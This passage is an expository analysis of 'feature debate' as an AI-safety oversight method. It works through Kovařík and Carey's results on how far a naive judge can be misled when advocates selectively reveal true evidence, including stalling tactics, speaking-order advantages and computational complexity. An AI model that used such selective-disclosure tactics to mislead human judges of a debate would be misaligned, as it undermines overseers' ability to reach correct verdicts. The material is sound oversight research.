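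This count assumes that every turn revealed a relevant finding. The assumption holds in the main example with five turns each and no passing, where the bound is 0.5 × (11 − 10) = 0.5, equal to the error. If Pro can pass, the advocates reveal only six findings and five stay hidden. The formula would still give 0.5, but the error is 2.5. The judge should therefore count the findings that are still hidden. Five findings of strength at most 0.5 give a bound of 2.5, which again equals the error.

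Treating the two sides separately gives a tighter result. If *m* findings are still hidden after the last turn and passing is allowed, then

$$\text{final log-odds}-m\,s_{\text{Con}}\;\le\;\text{full-evidence log-odds}\;\le\;\text{final log-odds}+m\,s_{\text{Pro}} .$$

In the game with five turns each, *s*_Pro is 0 because Pro passes, so a judge who ends at 0.38 can conclude that the full-evidence posterior lies between 0.05 and 0.38. A bound of 2.5 in both directions would have allowed values up to 0.88.

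If the rules forbid passing, the judge can work out the full-evidence posterior exactly. Pro's and Con's last findings each had a weight of −0.5, so the one hidden finding can't be more favourable than that to either advocate. Its weight must also be −0.5, which puts the full-evidence posterior at 0.05.

All of these bounds require an upper limit on the number of hidden findings. A judge who knows the network can safely count every unrevealed variable as a possible finding, but the resulting bound may be too loose to help. A hundred hidden findings of strength up to 0.5 could shift the log-odds by as much as 50, so the bound would rule out almost nothing. The bound is much more useful when the last findings revealed were weak and few remain hidden. A shift in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter of the shift, so twenty hidden findings of strength 0.01 could move the judge's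 belief by no more than 0.05.

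## How wrong can the judge be when the meaning of one finding depends on others?

The judge can be almost completely wrong, even when each advocate would need only one more turn to reveal everything relevant. The limits in the previous section assume that every finding has a fixed weight. When findings depend on one another, a finding that hardly changes the judge's belief now might settle the question if revealed later.

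Kovařík and Carey construct several kinds of question that cause this problem. The versions below are all about a lamp, and H is the hypothesis that it is lit.

### Five switches in series

Suppose the lamp is lit only if five switches are all closed. Each is closed with probability 0.5, independently of the others, so the prior probability of H, the hypothesis that the lamp is lit, is 1/32, or about 0.03. All five switches are closed, so the full-evidence posterior is 1. Each advocate has three turns.

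Pro reveals three closed switches and Con passes every time. Two switches stay hidden, so the judge ends at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, an error of 0.75. With K such switches and a smaller budget of N turns each, the final belief is

$$P(H \mid N \text{ closed switches}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K-N}.$$

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side has to show much more than the other. Pro needs five turns to prove that the lamp is lit, while Con could prove in one turn that it is off if any switch were open. If passing were banned, the advocates would have to reveal all five switches within the six turns, unless Con had irrelevant findings to reveal instead.

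The judge can't use the strength of the last finding to limit the effect of those still hidden, as was possible with independent evidence. The third closed switch raises the odds of H from 1/7 to 1/3, a factor of about 2.3. The full-evidence posterior is 1, but a judge who assumed that neither hidden switch could have a stronger effect than the third would put it at 0.64 at most. That assumption is wrong because each closed switch raises the odds by a larger factor when the judge already knows that others are closed.

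### A lamp that every switch toggles

Now suppose the five switches work like those in a stairwell, where flipping any one turns the lamp on or off. The lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are up. Each switch is up with probability 0.5. In this case all five are up, so the lamp is lit.

Until the advocates reveal the last switch, the judge's belief stays at exactly 0.5, because one hidden switch is equally likely to make the total even or odd. With four turns each, Pro can reveal four switches, but Con passes and the judge learns nothing about the lamp. If the lamp were off, Con would want to reveal everything and Pro would pass, again leaving the judge at 0.5. A fifth turn each would remove the whole error.

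The belief behaves differently if the judge expects nearly every switch to be down. Suppose each switch is up with probability 0.01, but all five are up. The table compares this case with the two lamps above.

| Switches revealed (all closed, or all up) | Series lamp, even odds | Toggling lamp, even odds | Toggling lamp, switches rarely up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
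| 2 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the judge is confident at every stage but changes sides with every switch revealed. The judge always expects no more switches to be up, and is wrong each time. The instrument with two faults is the smallest example of this pattern. This pattern can give a large advantage to whoever speaks last, which is the subject of the next section.

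### One turn too few

Proposition 9 guaranteed an error of 0 when the answer depends on no more features than each side has turns. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 10 shows that if the answer depends on just one more feature than each side has turns, the error can be 1 in the worst world, and for some questions it is 1/2 on average.

The worst case comes from a version of the series lamp in which the hidden switch is unlikely to be closed. With five switches, four turns per advocate and even odds for each switch, the judge ends at 0.5, an error of 0.5. If each switch is instead closed with probability 0.01, the judge ends at 0.01 when the right answer is 1, an error of 0.99.

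Kovařík and Carey's proof makes the error as large as possible by using continuous features. In the lamp example, this means replacing the five switches with dials. Each dial can point anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal density, and the lamp is lit only if every dial points to exactly 1. A hidden dial has probability zero of doing so. Even when the lamp is lit, the judge's belief that it is lit therefore stays at 0 until all five dials are revealed, and the error until then is exactly 1.

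A finite network in which every combination of findings has positive probability can come arbitrarily close to this, but can't reach it. Once a judge's belief is 0, no finding the judge considered possible can raise it.

Kovařík and Carey note that a continuous function, without the jump at exactly 1, can come close to the same result. For example, the answer could be the product of the five dial readings, each raised to the power *m*. If all five read 1, the right answer is 1, but a judge who has seen only four expects the last factor, and therefore the answer, to be 1/(*m* + 1), which is 0.01 when *m* is 99.

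The average error of 1/2 comes from the toggling lamp with even odds. Four turns each leave the judge at 0.5 whichever switches are up, and the right answer is always 0 or 1, so the error is 1/2 in every world. The average error is much smaller for the series lamp. With even odds and three turns each, the judge goes wrong only when all five switches are closed, because otherwise Con reveals an open one. This makes the average error 0.75/32, or about 0.02, compared with about 0.06 for a judge who hears nothing.

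### A blown fuse and a bypass

An advocate can also use a true finding to waste the opponent's turns. Suppose the lamp has two switches in series, each closed with probability 0.5, and a fuse that has blown with probability 0.01. A blown fuse puts the lamp out unless a bypass wire, present with probability 0.01, carries the current around it. The switches, fuse and bypass are all independent. In fact both switches are closed, the fuse has blown and the bypass is present, so the lamp is lit.

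The fuse and the bypass barely change the judge's starting belief, which is 0.2475 instead of 0.25. But if each side has two turns and Pro uses both to reveal the switches, Con can reveal the blown fuse and lower the judge's belief to 0.01, the probability of a bypass. Pro does better by revealing the bypass and one switch, which leaves the judge's belief at 0.5. If Con speaks last, Pro must reveal the bypass before Con mentions the fuse.

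If the fuse had been intact, Pro could have used both turns on the switches and raised the judge's belief to 0.99. Because it wasn't, Pro lost a turn and the judge ended up about half as confident, even though the fuse has no effect on whether the lamp is lit.

Pro needs more turns if the remedy has several parts. Suppose the bypass consists of three links, each present with probability 0.01, and works only if all three are present. Pro then needs three turns to answer the fuse finding, which Con can still reveal in one.

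| Turns for each side | What Pro reveals | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | two links | 0.0025 |
| 3 | three links | 0.25 |
| 4 | three links and one switch | 0.5 |
| 5 | three links and both switches | 1 |

With three turns each, Pro uses all three to bring the judge back to roughly the starting belief. With two turns each, the judge ends almost certain that the lamp is off and would have done better without the debate. Kovařík and Carey point out that a question may contain many such problems, each with its own remedy, so the side with the wrong answer can stall until the judge runs out of patience.

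### Do these failures matter?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that these examples count much against debate. He would evaluate a debate by whether it makes the judge's belief more accurate, not by how far the final belief is from the truth. By that measure, debate does no harm in the toggling lamp example with even odds, because the judge starts and ends at 0.5. Shah thought it acceptable for debate to fail on some questions as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about them. Ideally, the judge would conclude that the debate was too short to provide evidence either way.

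Kovařík replied that he had a different use in mind, where someone starts with a belief they wouldn't act on, becomes fully convinced by a debate, and then acts. That person needs the final belief to be right, and an improvement on a poor starting belief may not be enough. He thought the better measure would depend on the application.

Shah's defence works for the toggling lamp but not for the blown fuse, where two turns each move the judge from about 0.25 to 0.0025 when the right answer is 1. His other reply, that a judge should expect constant surprise in a very surprising world, does cover the fuse. If each switch on the toggling lamp is up with probability 0.01, all five are up about once in ten billion cases. In 95% of cases none is up, and the judge's belief starts near 0 and stays there. The combination of two closed switches, a blown fuse and three links is also rare, occurring in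 about one case in 400 million.

This reply can be made exact. Let R be the revealed findings and T the values of all the hidden ones. H can be true together with T, or true without it, so the judge's belief is at least the probability of the first case:

$$P(H \mid R) \;\ge\; P(T \mid R)\,P(H \mid R, T).$$

The last factor is the full-evidence posterior. The same inequality holds for the probability that H is false, and the two together give

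$$\text{error} \;\le\; 1 - P(T \mid R).$$

When each advocate has three turns on the series lamp, the two hidden switches have a probability of 0.25 of both being closed, so the judge's error can be at most 0.75, and it reaches that limit. A judge can be off by 0.99 only if the hidden findings had a probability of at most 0.01 given the revealed ones.

Kovařík agreed that a judge with the correct prior sees wild swings only in unlikely worlds, but replied that a judge with a wrong prior can see them in typical ones. Suppose the judge thinks each switch on the toggling lamp is up with probability 0.01, when the true probability is 0.99. All five switches are then up in 95% of cases, so the swings in the table are typical of a debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a biased judge could make the other failures common too. Shah responded that any method of aligning AI has to assume that the information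 people provide is correct to some degree.

A correct prior does not guarantee that large errors are rare when advocates select the evidence. In the previous section, the judge became almost certain that a fair die was loaded, although its sixty throws were ordinary. This doesn't violate the inequality. Pro had put all ten sixes among the twenty revealed throws, and given those throws, it was extremely improbable that the forty hidden ones would contain no six. Shah's replies therefore answer the examples he discussed, but they don't show that selective disclosure is harmless in typical worlds.

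Shah objected more broadly that revealing features leaves out much of what debate is supposed to do, and that these examples would become easy if debaters could make larger claims and challenge each other's. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for questions like the series and toggling lamps, the number of bits the judge must inspect in such a debate grows only logarithmically with the number of switches. Kovařík agreed that challenges would resolve these examples, but he expected similar problems to appear in other forms, because some true claims will need more supporting argument than a given judge can follow.

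### When each feature matters less than the one before

The judge's error shrinks steadily if later features can change the answer only a little. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 13 covers a case in which the limit on each feature's effect is half the limit for the one before. Moving the *i*th feature by a distance *t* changes the quantity in question, *f*, by at most *Lt*/2ⁱ, where *L* is a constant. Since features lie between 0 and 1, the first can change *f* by at most *L*/2, the second by at most *L*/4, and all of them together by at most *L*.

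The result would follow immediately if each turn revealed a whole feature. An advocate with N turns could reveal the first N features, and the remaining features could change *f* by at most *L*/2ᴺ in total. With six turns each, the advocates would bring the judge within *L*/64 of the right answer.

Proposition 13 assumes that each turn reveals only part of a feature's value, as when a debater reveals which city someone lives in but not the full address. To model this, Kovařík and Carey write each feature in binary and let each turn reveal one bit. A feature with the value 0.75, for example, is 0.11 in binary. The first bit places it in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and the second places it in the upper half of what remains. The debaters must reveal the bits of a feature in order, so each turn halves the range of possible values for one feature.

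The proof gives each advocate a plan that works whatever the opponent does. Reveal a bit of feature 1, then a bit each of features 1 and 2, then a bit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After *n* of these passes, which take 1 + 2 + … + *n* turns, the advocate has revealed *n* bits of feature 1, *n* − 1 bits of feature 2, and so on down to one bit of feature *n*. Feature *i* therefore has a remaining range of width 1/2ⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ. Multiplying this by its importance, *L*/2ⁱ, gives *L*/2ⁿ⁺¹, the same for each of the *n* features. The features that the advocate has not touched can add at most *L*/2ⁿ between them, so the total uncertainty about *f* is at most

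$$n\cdot\frac{L}{2^{n+1}} + \frac{L}{2^{n}} \;=\; \frac{L\,(n+2)}{2^{n+1}}.$$

The judge's belief is an average of *f* over the worlds that fit the revealed bits, so it can't differ from the true value by more than this limit. Extra bits from the opponent can only rule out some of those worlds. Pro can use the plan to keep the belief from ending too low, and Con can use it to keep the belief from ending too high, so the limit applies to both game values.

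| Turns for each side | Largest possible error, as a share of *L* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.11 |
| 55 | 0.006 |

Kovařík and Carey state the limit more simply as *L*/2^⌊√N⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is correct for long debates but too low for some short ones. With six turns each, it gives 0.25*L*, while the proof only establishes a limit of 0.31*L*. That limit can't be lowered in general, because the error can come arbitrarily close to it when the judge thinks each bit is almost certainly 0 but every bit is 1.

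The limit on the judge's error holds for every world that fits the revealed bits, so it holds even if the judge's prior is wrong. But the judge must be right about how *f* depends on the features. The lamps fail the condition when *L* is 1, because a single switch can change the answer from 0 to 1.

A question can also be robust because many findings matter equally and none is decisive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures this robustness for debates in which one debater supports a conclusion with many smaller claims, some of which may be false. The paper gives each claim a weight, so that any group of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The conclusion's sensitivity is the smallest total weight, across all the claims, that meets this condition. If the conclusion requires all *n* claims to be true, any one error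 overturns it, so each claim needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is *n*. If the conclusion requires only a majority and two-thirds of the claims are supposedly true, at least a sixth of all the claims must be wrong to overturn it, and the sensitivity is only 4, however many claims there are. Someone who checks one claim, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error if the conclusion is false.

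Low sensitivity helps much less when the advocates choose which findings the judge sees. Suppose the lamp is lit if at least 50 of 99 switches are closed, each switch is closed with probability 0.5, and 66 are in fact closed. With ten turns each, Pro reveals ten closed switches and Con reveals ten open ones, so the judge's belief that the lamp is lit stays at 0.5. It stays there for any budget up to 33 turns each, because Con has 33 open switches to reveal. With 40 turns each, the belief reaches 0.92, and Pro needs 50 turns to prove that the lamp is lit. A judge who looked at ten switches chosen at random would usually see more closed than open.

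## Does it matter who speaks first and who speaks last?

Turn order can matter a great deal when findings depend on one another and budgets are small. It makes no difference if each side can reveal a screening set, or if the findings are independent given H. Its effect is extreme for the toggling lamp with switches that are rarely up, because every revealed switch reverses the judge's belief. If all five switches are up and each advocate has one turn, the judge's belief that the lamp is lit ends at 0.05 when Con speaks last and at 0.96 when Pro does.

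### Solving the two-fault game

The example of the doubly faulty instrument is small enough to solve completely. The judge's belief is 0.18 when nothing is revealed, 0.9 when one fault is revealed, and 0, the right answer, when both are. If each advocate has one turn and may pass, there are eight possible games, since the two faults are interchangeable.

| Opening | Reply | Final belief | Best reply? |
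|---|---|---|---|
| Pro passes | Con passes | 0.18 | yes |
| Pro passes | Con reveals a fault | 0.9 | no |
| Pro reveals a fault | Con passes | 0.9 | no |
| Pro reveals a fault | Con reveals the other | 0 | yes |
| Con passes | Pro passes | 0.18 | no |
| Con passes | Pro reveals a fault | 0.9 | yes |
| Con reveals a fault | Pro passes | 0.9 | yes |
| Con reveals a fault | Pro reveals the other | 0 | no |

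If Pro starts, revealing a fault leads to 0 and passing leads to 0.18, so Pro passes and the judge stays at 0.18. If Con starts, both openings lead to 0.9. The order gap, the difference between the two game values, is therefore 0.72. Neither order brings the judge to 0, because Con can reveal only one fault and Pro will not reveal the other.

With two turns each, the belief ends at 0 whichever advocate starts. Suppose Pro starts. If Pro reveals a fault, Con reveals the other and the belief falls to 0. If Pro passes, Con should reveal a fault, even though this raises the belief to 0.9, because the second fault will then come out on either Pro's next turn or Con's last. If Con had passed too, each advocate would have had one turn left, and the belief would have ended at 0.18, as in the one-turn game.

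If Con starts, Con must reveal a fault immediately. If Pro then passes, Con reveals the other fault, and Pro's last turn can't undo it. If Con opens with a pass instead, Pro also passes, because revealing a fault would leave Con a turn to reveal the other. The remaining one-turn game then ends at 0.9.

### Why speaking second never hurts

With equal budgets, an advocate never does worse by speaking second than by speaking first. In symbols, for every network and every set of findings,

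$$V_{\text{Pro first}} \;\le\; V_{\text{Con first}}.$$

Kovařík and Carey derive this from a standard inequality, which holds for any function φ of two choices:

$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x \varphi(x,y).$$

Choosing after seeing the opponent's choice is never worse than choosing first, as long as one side's choice doesn't restrict the other's options. In feature debate, nobody may repeat a feature, so each choice removes an option from the opponent, and choosing first can be better. For example, if two captains each pick one player from a pool of one strong and one weak player, the captain who picks first gets the strong player.

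Allowing passes removes this difficulty. Repeating a finding gives the judge no new information, so it can count as a pass. Both sides then always have the same options, and the inequality applies round by round. The result also holds when nobody may pass, but the proof then has to use the fact that, unlike with players, it makes no difference which side revealed a finding.

Let S be the set of findings already revealed. Let Aₙ(S) be the final belief under best play when Pro starts and each side has *n* turns left, and let Bₙ(S) be the final belief when Con starts. The proof that Aₙ(S) ≤ Bₙ(S) is by induction on *n*. With no turns left, both equal P(H | S). Now assume the inequality holds for *n* − 1 turns, whatever has been revealed.

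Let *i* be Pro's best opening when Pro starts, and *j* Con's best opening when Con starts. If these are different findings, Con could answer *i* with *j*, and Pro could answer *j* with *i*. Both exchanges leave the same findings on the table, so

$$A_n(S)\;\le\;A_{n-1}(S\cup\{i,j\})\;\le\;B_{n-1}(S\cup\{i,j\})\;\le\;B_n(S).$$

The first step holds because *j* is only one of Con's possible replies, and Con's best reply may push the belief lower. The second step is the induction assumption. The third step holds because *i* is only one of Pro's possible replies, and Pro's best reply may push the belief higher. The same chain applies if one or both openings are passes, with nothing added for a pass.

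If *i* and *j* are the same finding, neither side can use it as a reply. Let *k* be any other legal reply. Con could answer *i* with *k* when Pro starts, and Pro could do the same when Con starts, so the chain holds with *k* in place of *j*. If there is no legal reply, every finding has already been revealed and the two values are equal.

Irving and colleagues give an informal version of this argument for their game of hidden pixels, in which the honest player did win more often when moving second. They reason that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could steal it by ignoring the opponent's latest move each time. This reasoning doesn't cover the situation where the stolen strategy calls for the pixel that the opponent has just revealed, but the case where *i* and *j* coincide does.

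The same comparison works for any two neighbouring turns, so an advocate never does worse by swapping a turn with the opponent's next one. An extra turn at the end can help even more. In the two-fault game with one turn each, Pro gets only 0.18 by speaking first, but a rebuttal after Con's turn would raise this to 0.9. Legal systems differ on who gets this advantage. In American federal trials, the prosecution gives the first closing argument and a rebuttal after the defence replies, while German law guarantees the defendant the last word.

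### The order gap as a warning sign

A judge who doesn't know the full-evidence posterior *p*\* can still learn something by having the debate run in both orders before separate judges. If the two final beliefs differ, they can't both equal *p*\*. The larger of two distances is at least their average, and the two distances to *p*\* together are at least as long as the gap, so

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(|V_{\text{Pro first}}-p^{*}|+|V_{\text{Con first}}-p^{*}|\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(V_{\text{Con first}}-V_{\text{Pro first}}\Big).$$

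In the two-fault game, the gap of 0.72 implies an error of at least 0.36, but the actual error is 0.9. The bound is exact only when *p*\* lies halfway between the two values, and here *p*\* lies outside their range.

The gap also shows up in the debaters' rewards in feature debate. Suppose their answers for the doubly faulty instrument are 0.3 and 0.7. If the debater who answered 0.3 speaks second, the judge ends at 0.18 and that debater receives 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.4. If the debater who answered 0.7 speaks second, the judge ends at 0.9 and that debater receives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Kovařík and Carey prove in Corollary 11 that whenever both answers lie between the two game values, the second speaker's reward equals the distance between the answers. They therefore recommend reversing the order as a check. If the rewards change significantly, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

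In this example, a debater does worse on average by giving the correct answer. Suppose one debater answers 0, which is correct, and the other answers 0.5. The correct debater gains 0.14 when speaking second but loses 0.5 when speaking first, for an average loss of 0.18. Any answer from 0.18 to 0.9 would have broken even against 0.5.

However, a gap of zero does not show that the judge is right. With five closed switches in series and three turns each, the judge ends at 0.25 whoever starts, when the right answer is 1. Independent evidence never produces a gap, yet the judge was still badly wrong when one side had one strong finding and the other had ten weak ones. The test detects errors that depend on who speaks last but misses those that occur because one side needs more turns than it has.

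### Random order and simultaneous disclosure

Kovařík and Carey do not regard the second speaker's advantage as a direct concern, because a designer can easily randomise the order or make the advocates move simultaneously. Both remedies treat the advocates equally, but neither leads the judge to the right answer in the two-fault game.

If each advocate gets one turn and the order is random, the final belief is 0.18 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The average is 0.54, which is also the average error because the right answer is 0.

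When the advocates disclose simultaneously, each decides whether to reveal a fault without seeing the other's choice. If both reveal one, the judge's belief ends at 0.9 when they pick the same fault, as Pro wants, and at 0 when they pick different faults, as Con wants. Each picks between the faults at random, because the opponent could exploit any preference. The judge's belief when both reveal a fault therefore averages 0.45.

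| | Con passes | Con reveals a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pro passes | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Pro reveals a fault | 0.9 | 0.45 on average |

No fixed choice is safe for either side, so both must also randomise between passing and revealing. Let Pro reveal a fault with probability *x*. The average belief is 0.18 + 0.72*x* if Con passes and 0.9 − 0.45*x* if Con reveals. Pro maximises the lower of the two by making them equal:

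$$0.18+0.72x = 0.9-0.45x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\tfrac{8}{13}\approx 0.62,$$

which gives an average belief of about 0.62. The table is symmetric, so Con also reveals with probability 8/13, and this holds Pro to the same average.

With simultaneous disclosure, the judge ends at 0 when both advocates reveal and pick different faults, which has a probability of about 0.19. But the judge ends at 0.9 about two-thirds of the time, so the average error is larger than with a random order. In a one-turn game, even when the moves are simultaneous, Pro can secure an average of at least 0.18, the Pro-first value, and Con can hold it to at most 0.9, the Con-first value. Both remedies therefore give an average between 0.18 and 0.9, so neither could have produced an average of 0.

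Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves too, though they warn that the resulting game may be noisier or harder to learn. They also propose copying the *komi* of Go, a fixed number of extra points for the player who moves second, to offset any advantage from the order. For the doubly faulty instrument, moving each result 0.36 towards the other would give 0.54 in both orders. But the correction would have to be set before anyone knew the facts. With one turn each, the judge ends at 0.9 if exactly one component is faulty and at 0.1 if neither is, whoever goes first. The order matters only when both are faulty, which happens once in a hundred cases, so a fixed correction would usually adjust results that the order hadn't affected.

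Irving and colleagues' remaining proposal is to play two debates, with each advocate starting one, and have the judge assess them together. In the two-fault game this does reach 0, because combining the findings from both debates in effect gives each advocate two turns, which is enough to reveal both faults. The improvement comes from the extra turns, not the symmetry. The drawback, they note, is that the judge has twice as much to take in.

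The case for simultaneous moves is stronger when senders choose experiments before anyone knows the results. Ravindran and Cui show that simultaneous moves guarantee full revelation for a wider range of opposed preferences than sequential moves do. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (Su and Subramanian, 2022) reports Li and Norman's related result that sequential persuasion is never more informative than simultaneous persuasion, and is strictly less informative when there are two possible states. Pro and Con already know the findings, so these results don't give a reason to prefer simultaneous disclosure in the two-fault game.

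### Speaking second to a judge who expects selection

The judge so far has been naive, but speaking second can still be an advantage when the judge knows that both sides choose what to present. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, model such a judge with a prosecution and a defence who share the same witnesses. The witnesses can't lie, and each side may call as many as it likes. Because the model can have several equilibria, D'Agostino and Seidmann say that a litigant prefers one order if every equilibrium under it is at least as good for that litigant as every equilibrium under the other order, and some equilibrium is better. They prove that a litigant can never prefer to go first but can prefer to go second.

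In their example, the defendant is one of four types, one guilty and three innocent. Witnesses 1 and 2 are each compatible with both innocence and guilt, while witness 3 proves guilt. Only witness 1 is available for the first innocent type, witnesses 1 and 2 for the second, and only witness 2 for the third. All three are available for the guilty type. Given the probabilities, the judge would convict if unable to tell the guilty type from the first innocent type, but would acquit if unable to tell the guilty type from either of the other two.

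If the defence goes first, there is an equilibrium in which a guilty defendant's lawyer calls only witness 1. The prosecution adds nothing, because the judge convicts on witness 1 alone. The first innocent defendant, who has no other witness, is convicted too.

This can't happen if the prosecution goes first. The judge would also have to convict on witnesses 1 and 2 together, because otherwise a guilty defendant could escape conviction by answering witness 1 with witness 2. But then the prosecution could win against the second innocent defendant by opening with witness 1, whatever the defence replied, which is impossible because the judge acquits that defendant in every equilibrium. So the judge always reaches the right verdict when the prosecution goes first. Both litigants prefer to go second, and the judge prefers the prosecution to go first.

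For a naive judge, turn order stops mattering once both sides can present everything. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model, it matters even though nothing limits the number of witnesses. They also consider letting the defence choose the order after seeing the evidence, as Italian criminal procedure allows the defence to suggest. They show that the defence would never prefer this arrangement to always going second, and that the judge would never prefer it to either fixed order. These results depend on both sides being able to call the same witnesses. When their witnesses differ, a litigant may prefer to go first.

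### When first impressions count for more

A human judge may give more weight to whatever comes first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about a detective story and pick the culprit. The models took turns giving three speeches each and were told not to invent facts. Readers chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates where neither side used a deliberately manipulative style, the figures were 75% and 32%.

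These figures probably don't measure the effect of order alone. The study used only four stories, and everyone who read a given story saw the same speaking order. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories, so the culprit may have spoken first in the easier ones. D'Agostino and Seidmann describe the evidence from mock juries, which hear fixed evidence in different orders, as mixed.

Language models show a similar tendency when they debate each other. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong model influences a group's majority answer more when it speaks before two weaker models than after them, and that the group's answers are also more accurate with the strong model first. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the model that opened a discussion won more often than chance, whichever side it argued.

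Any bias human judges have towards the first speaker works against the strategic advantage of replying, and could cancel it out. A designer who ran a debate in both orders might then find no gap between the results, even though the second speaker was choosing evidence to exploit what the first had revealed. A large gap would still be a warning that speaking order affects the verdict, whatever the cause.

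## Why is the two-sided game harder to compute than one-sided selection?

An eight-line table was enough to solve the two-fault game, but the number of possible games grows very quickly with the number of findings. An advocate working alone only has to choose a good set of findings to reveal. With an opponent, the advocate needs an opening that works against every reply, then an answer to each reply, and so on to the last turn. Complexity theory can measure how much harder this is, because it classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

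### The classes involved

A problem is in *P* if a computer can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. It is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known way of finding one is significantly faster than trying every group. Another NP problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether a Boolean formula (variables joined by AND, OR and NOT) is true for at least one setting of its variables.

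The standard problem for the complexity class *PP* is to decide whether most settings of a formula's variables make it true (Kwisthout, 2022, *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*). PP also captures exact inference in Bayesian networks. If the variables are fair coins and H is true exactly when the formula is, then H has a probability above 0.5 if and only if most settings make the formula true. Conversely, any question about whether a posterior exceeds a threshold can be translated into a question about whether most settings make a formula true.

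The class *NP with a PP oracle* contains problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly with the help of an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any PP question in one step. *PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Its standard problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true:

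$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\;\varphi(x_1,\ldots,x_n).$$

The quantified formula is true if there is a value of *x*₁ such that, for every value of *x*₂, there is a value of *x*₃, and so on, that makes φ true. Equivalently, if two players take turns setting the variables, the formula is true when the first player can make φ true whatever the second does.

Each of these classes contains the ones before it. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

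These labels only compare problems to each other. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. Even whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Stronger assumptions about hardness can turn out to be false. Many results relied on the hypothesis that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. The algorithm is still far from polynomial, and it doesn't extend to NP problems in general.

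### What one advocate has to solve

Suppose Pro is alone and may reveal up to N findings. Pro wants to know whether some set S of at most N findings lifts the judge's belief above a threshold *t*:

$$\exists S:\quad |S|\le N \;\text{ and }\; P(H\mid S)>t.$$

Someone who guesses the right set can confirm it with a single inference, so the problem is in NP with a PP oracle.

A larger version of the faulty instrument shows that choosing the set is hard even when inference is easy. Suppose the instrument has *n* components, each of which independently develops a fault with probability 1/(4*n*), and all *n* faults have in fact occurred. Take any Boolean formula with *n* variables, where each variable is true if the corresponding component is faulty and false otherwise. Let H be the hypothesis that the formula is true. A network can represent the formula with one small table for each AND, OR and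 NOT.

When Pro reveals some of the faults, the judge thinks that the other components are probably sound, because the probability that at least one of them is faulty is at most *n* × 1/(4*n*) = 1/4. The judge's belief therefore ends at 3/4 or more if the revealed faults make the formula true, and at 1/4 or less if they don't. Pro can lift the belief above 1/2 only if the formula is satisfiable, so Pro's problem is NP-hard, even with an unlimited budget.

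The problem becomes even harder if the formula also depends on unobserved fair coins. If the faults are rare enough, Pro has to find a set of faults that makes the formula true for most outcomes of the coins. That problem is complete for NP with a PP oracle, so one-sided selection in general networks is at least as hard as any problem in that class.

### When a second advocate adds no difficulty

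If the findings are independent given H, each advocate can sort them by weight and reveal the N strongest in their favour. The opponent's moves don't change this plan, so two advocates need no more computation than one.

A small fixed budget also keeps the game manageable. The number of possible games can be enormous, but many end with the same set of findings revealed, and the naive judge's final belief depends only on that set.

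| Findings | Reveals by each side | Move sequences without passing | Final sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1,560 | 780 |
| 40 | 3 | 2.76 billion | 3.84 million |
| 40 | 10 | 3.4 × 10²⁹ | 138 billion |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 × 10³⁹ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |

With 40 findings and three reveals each, every final set of six can arise in 720 orders. A computer can calculate the judge's belief for each of the 3.84 million sets of six, then work backwards to find the best move from each set of five, each set of four, and so on. If the advocates can pass, the game can also end with a smaller set, which brings the number of possible endings to about 4.6 million. For a fixed budget of N reveals each, the number of sets grows roughly as the number of findings to the power 2N. This growth is polynomial, but the power rises with the budget, and the last row of the table is already too large for this method.

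With a large enough budget, the two-sided game can be easier to compute than one-sided selection. If both sides can reveal a screening set, the game value equals the full-evidence posterior, which takes a single inference to compute. In the instrument with *n* components, Pro alone has to solve a satisfiability problem, but if Con can also reveal every fault, the result is the value of the formula with all its variables true. The difficulty therefore arises when budgets grow with the size of the network but are too small to reveal everything relevant.

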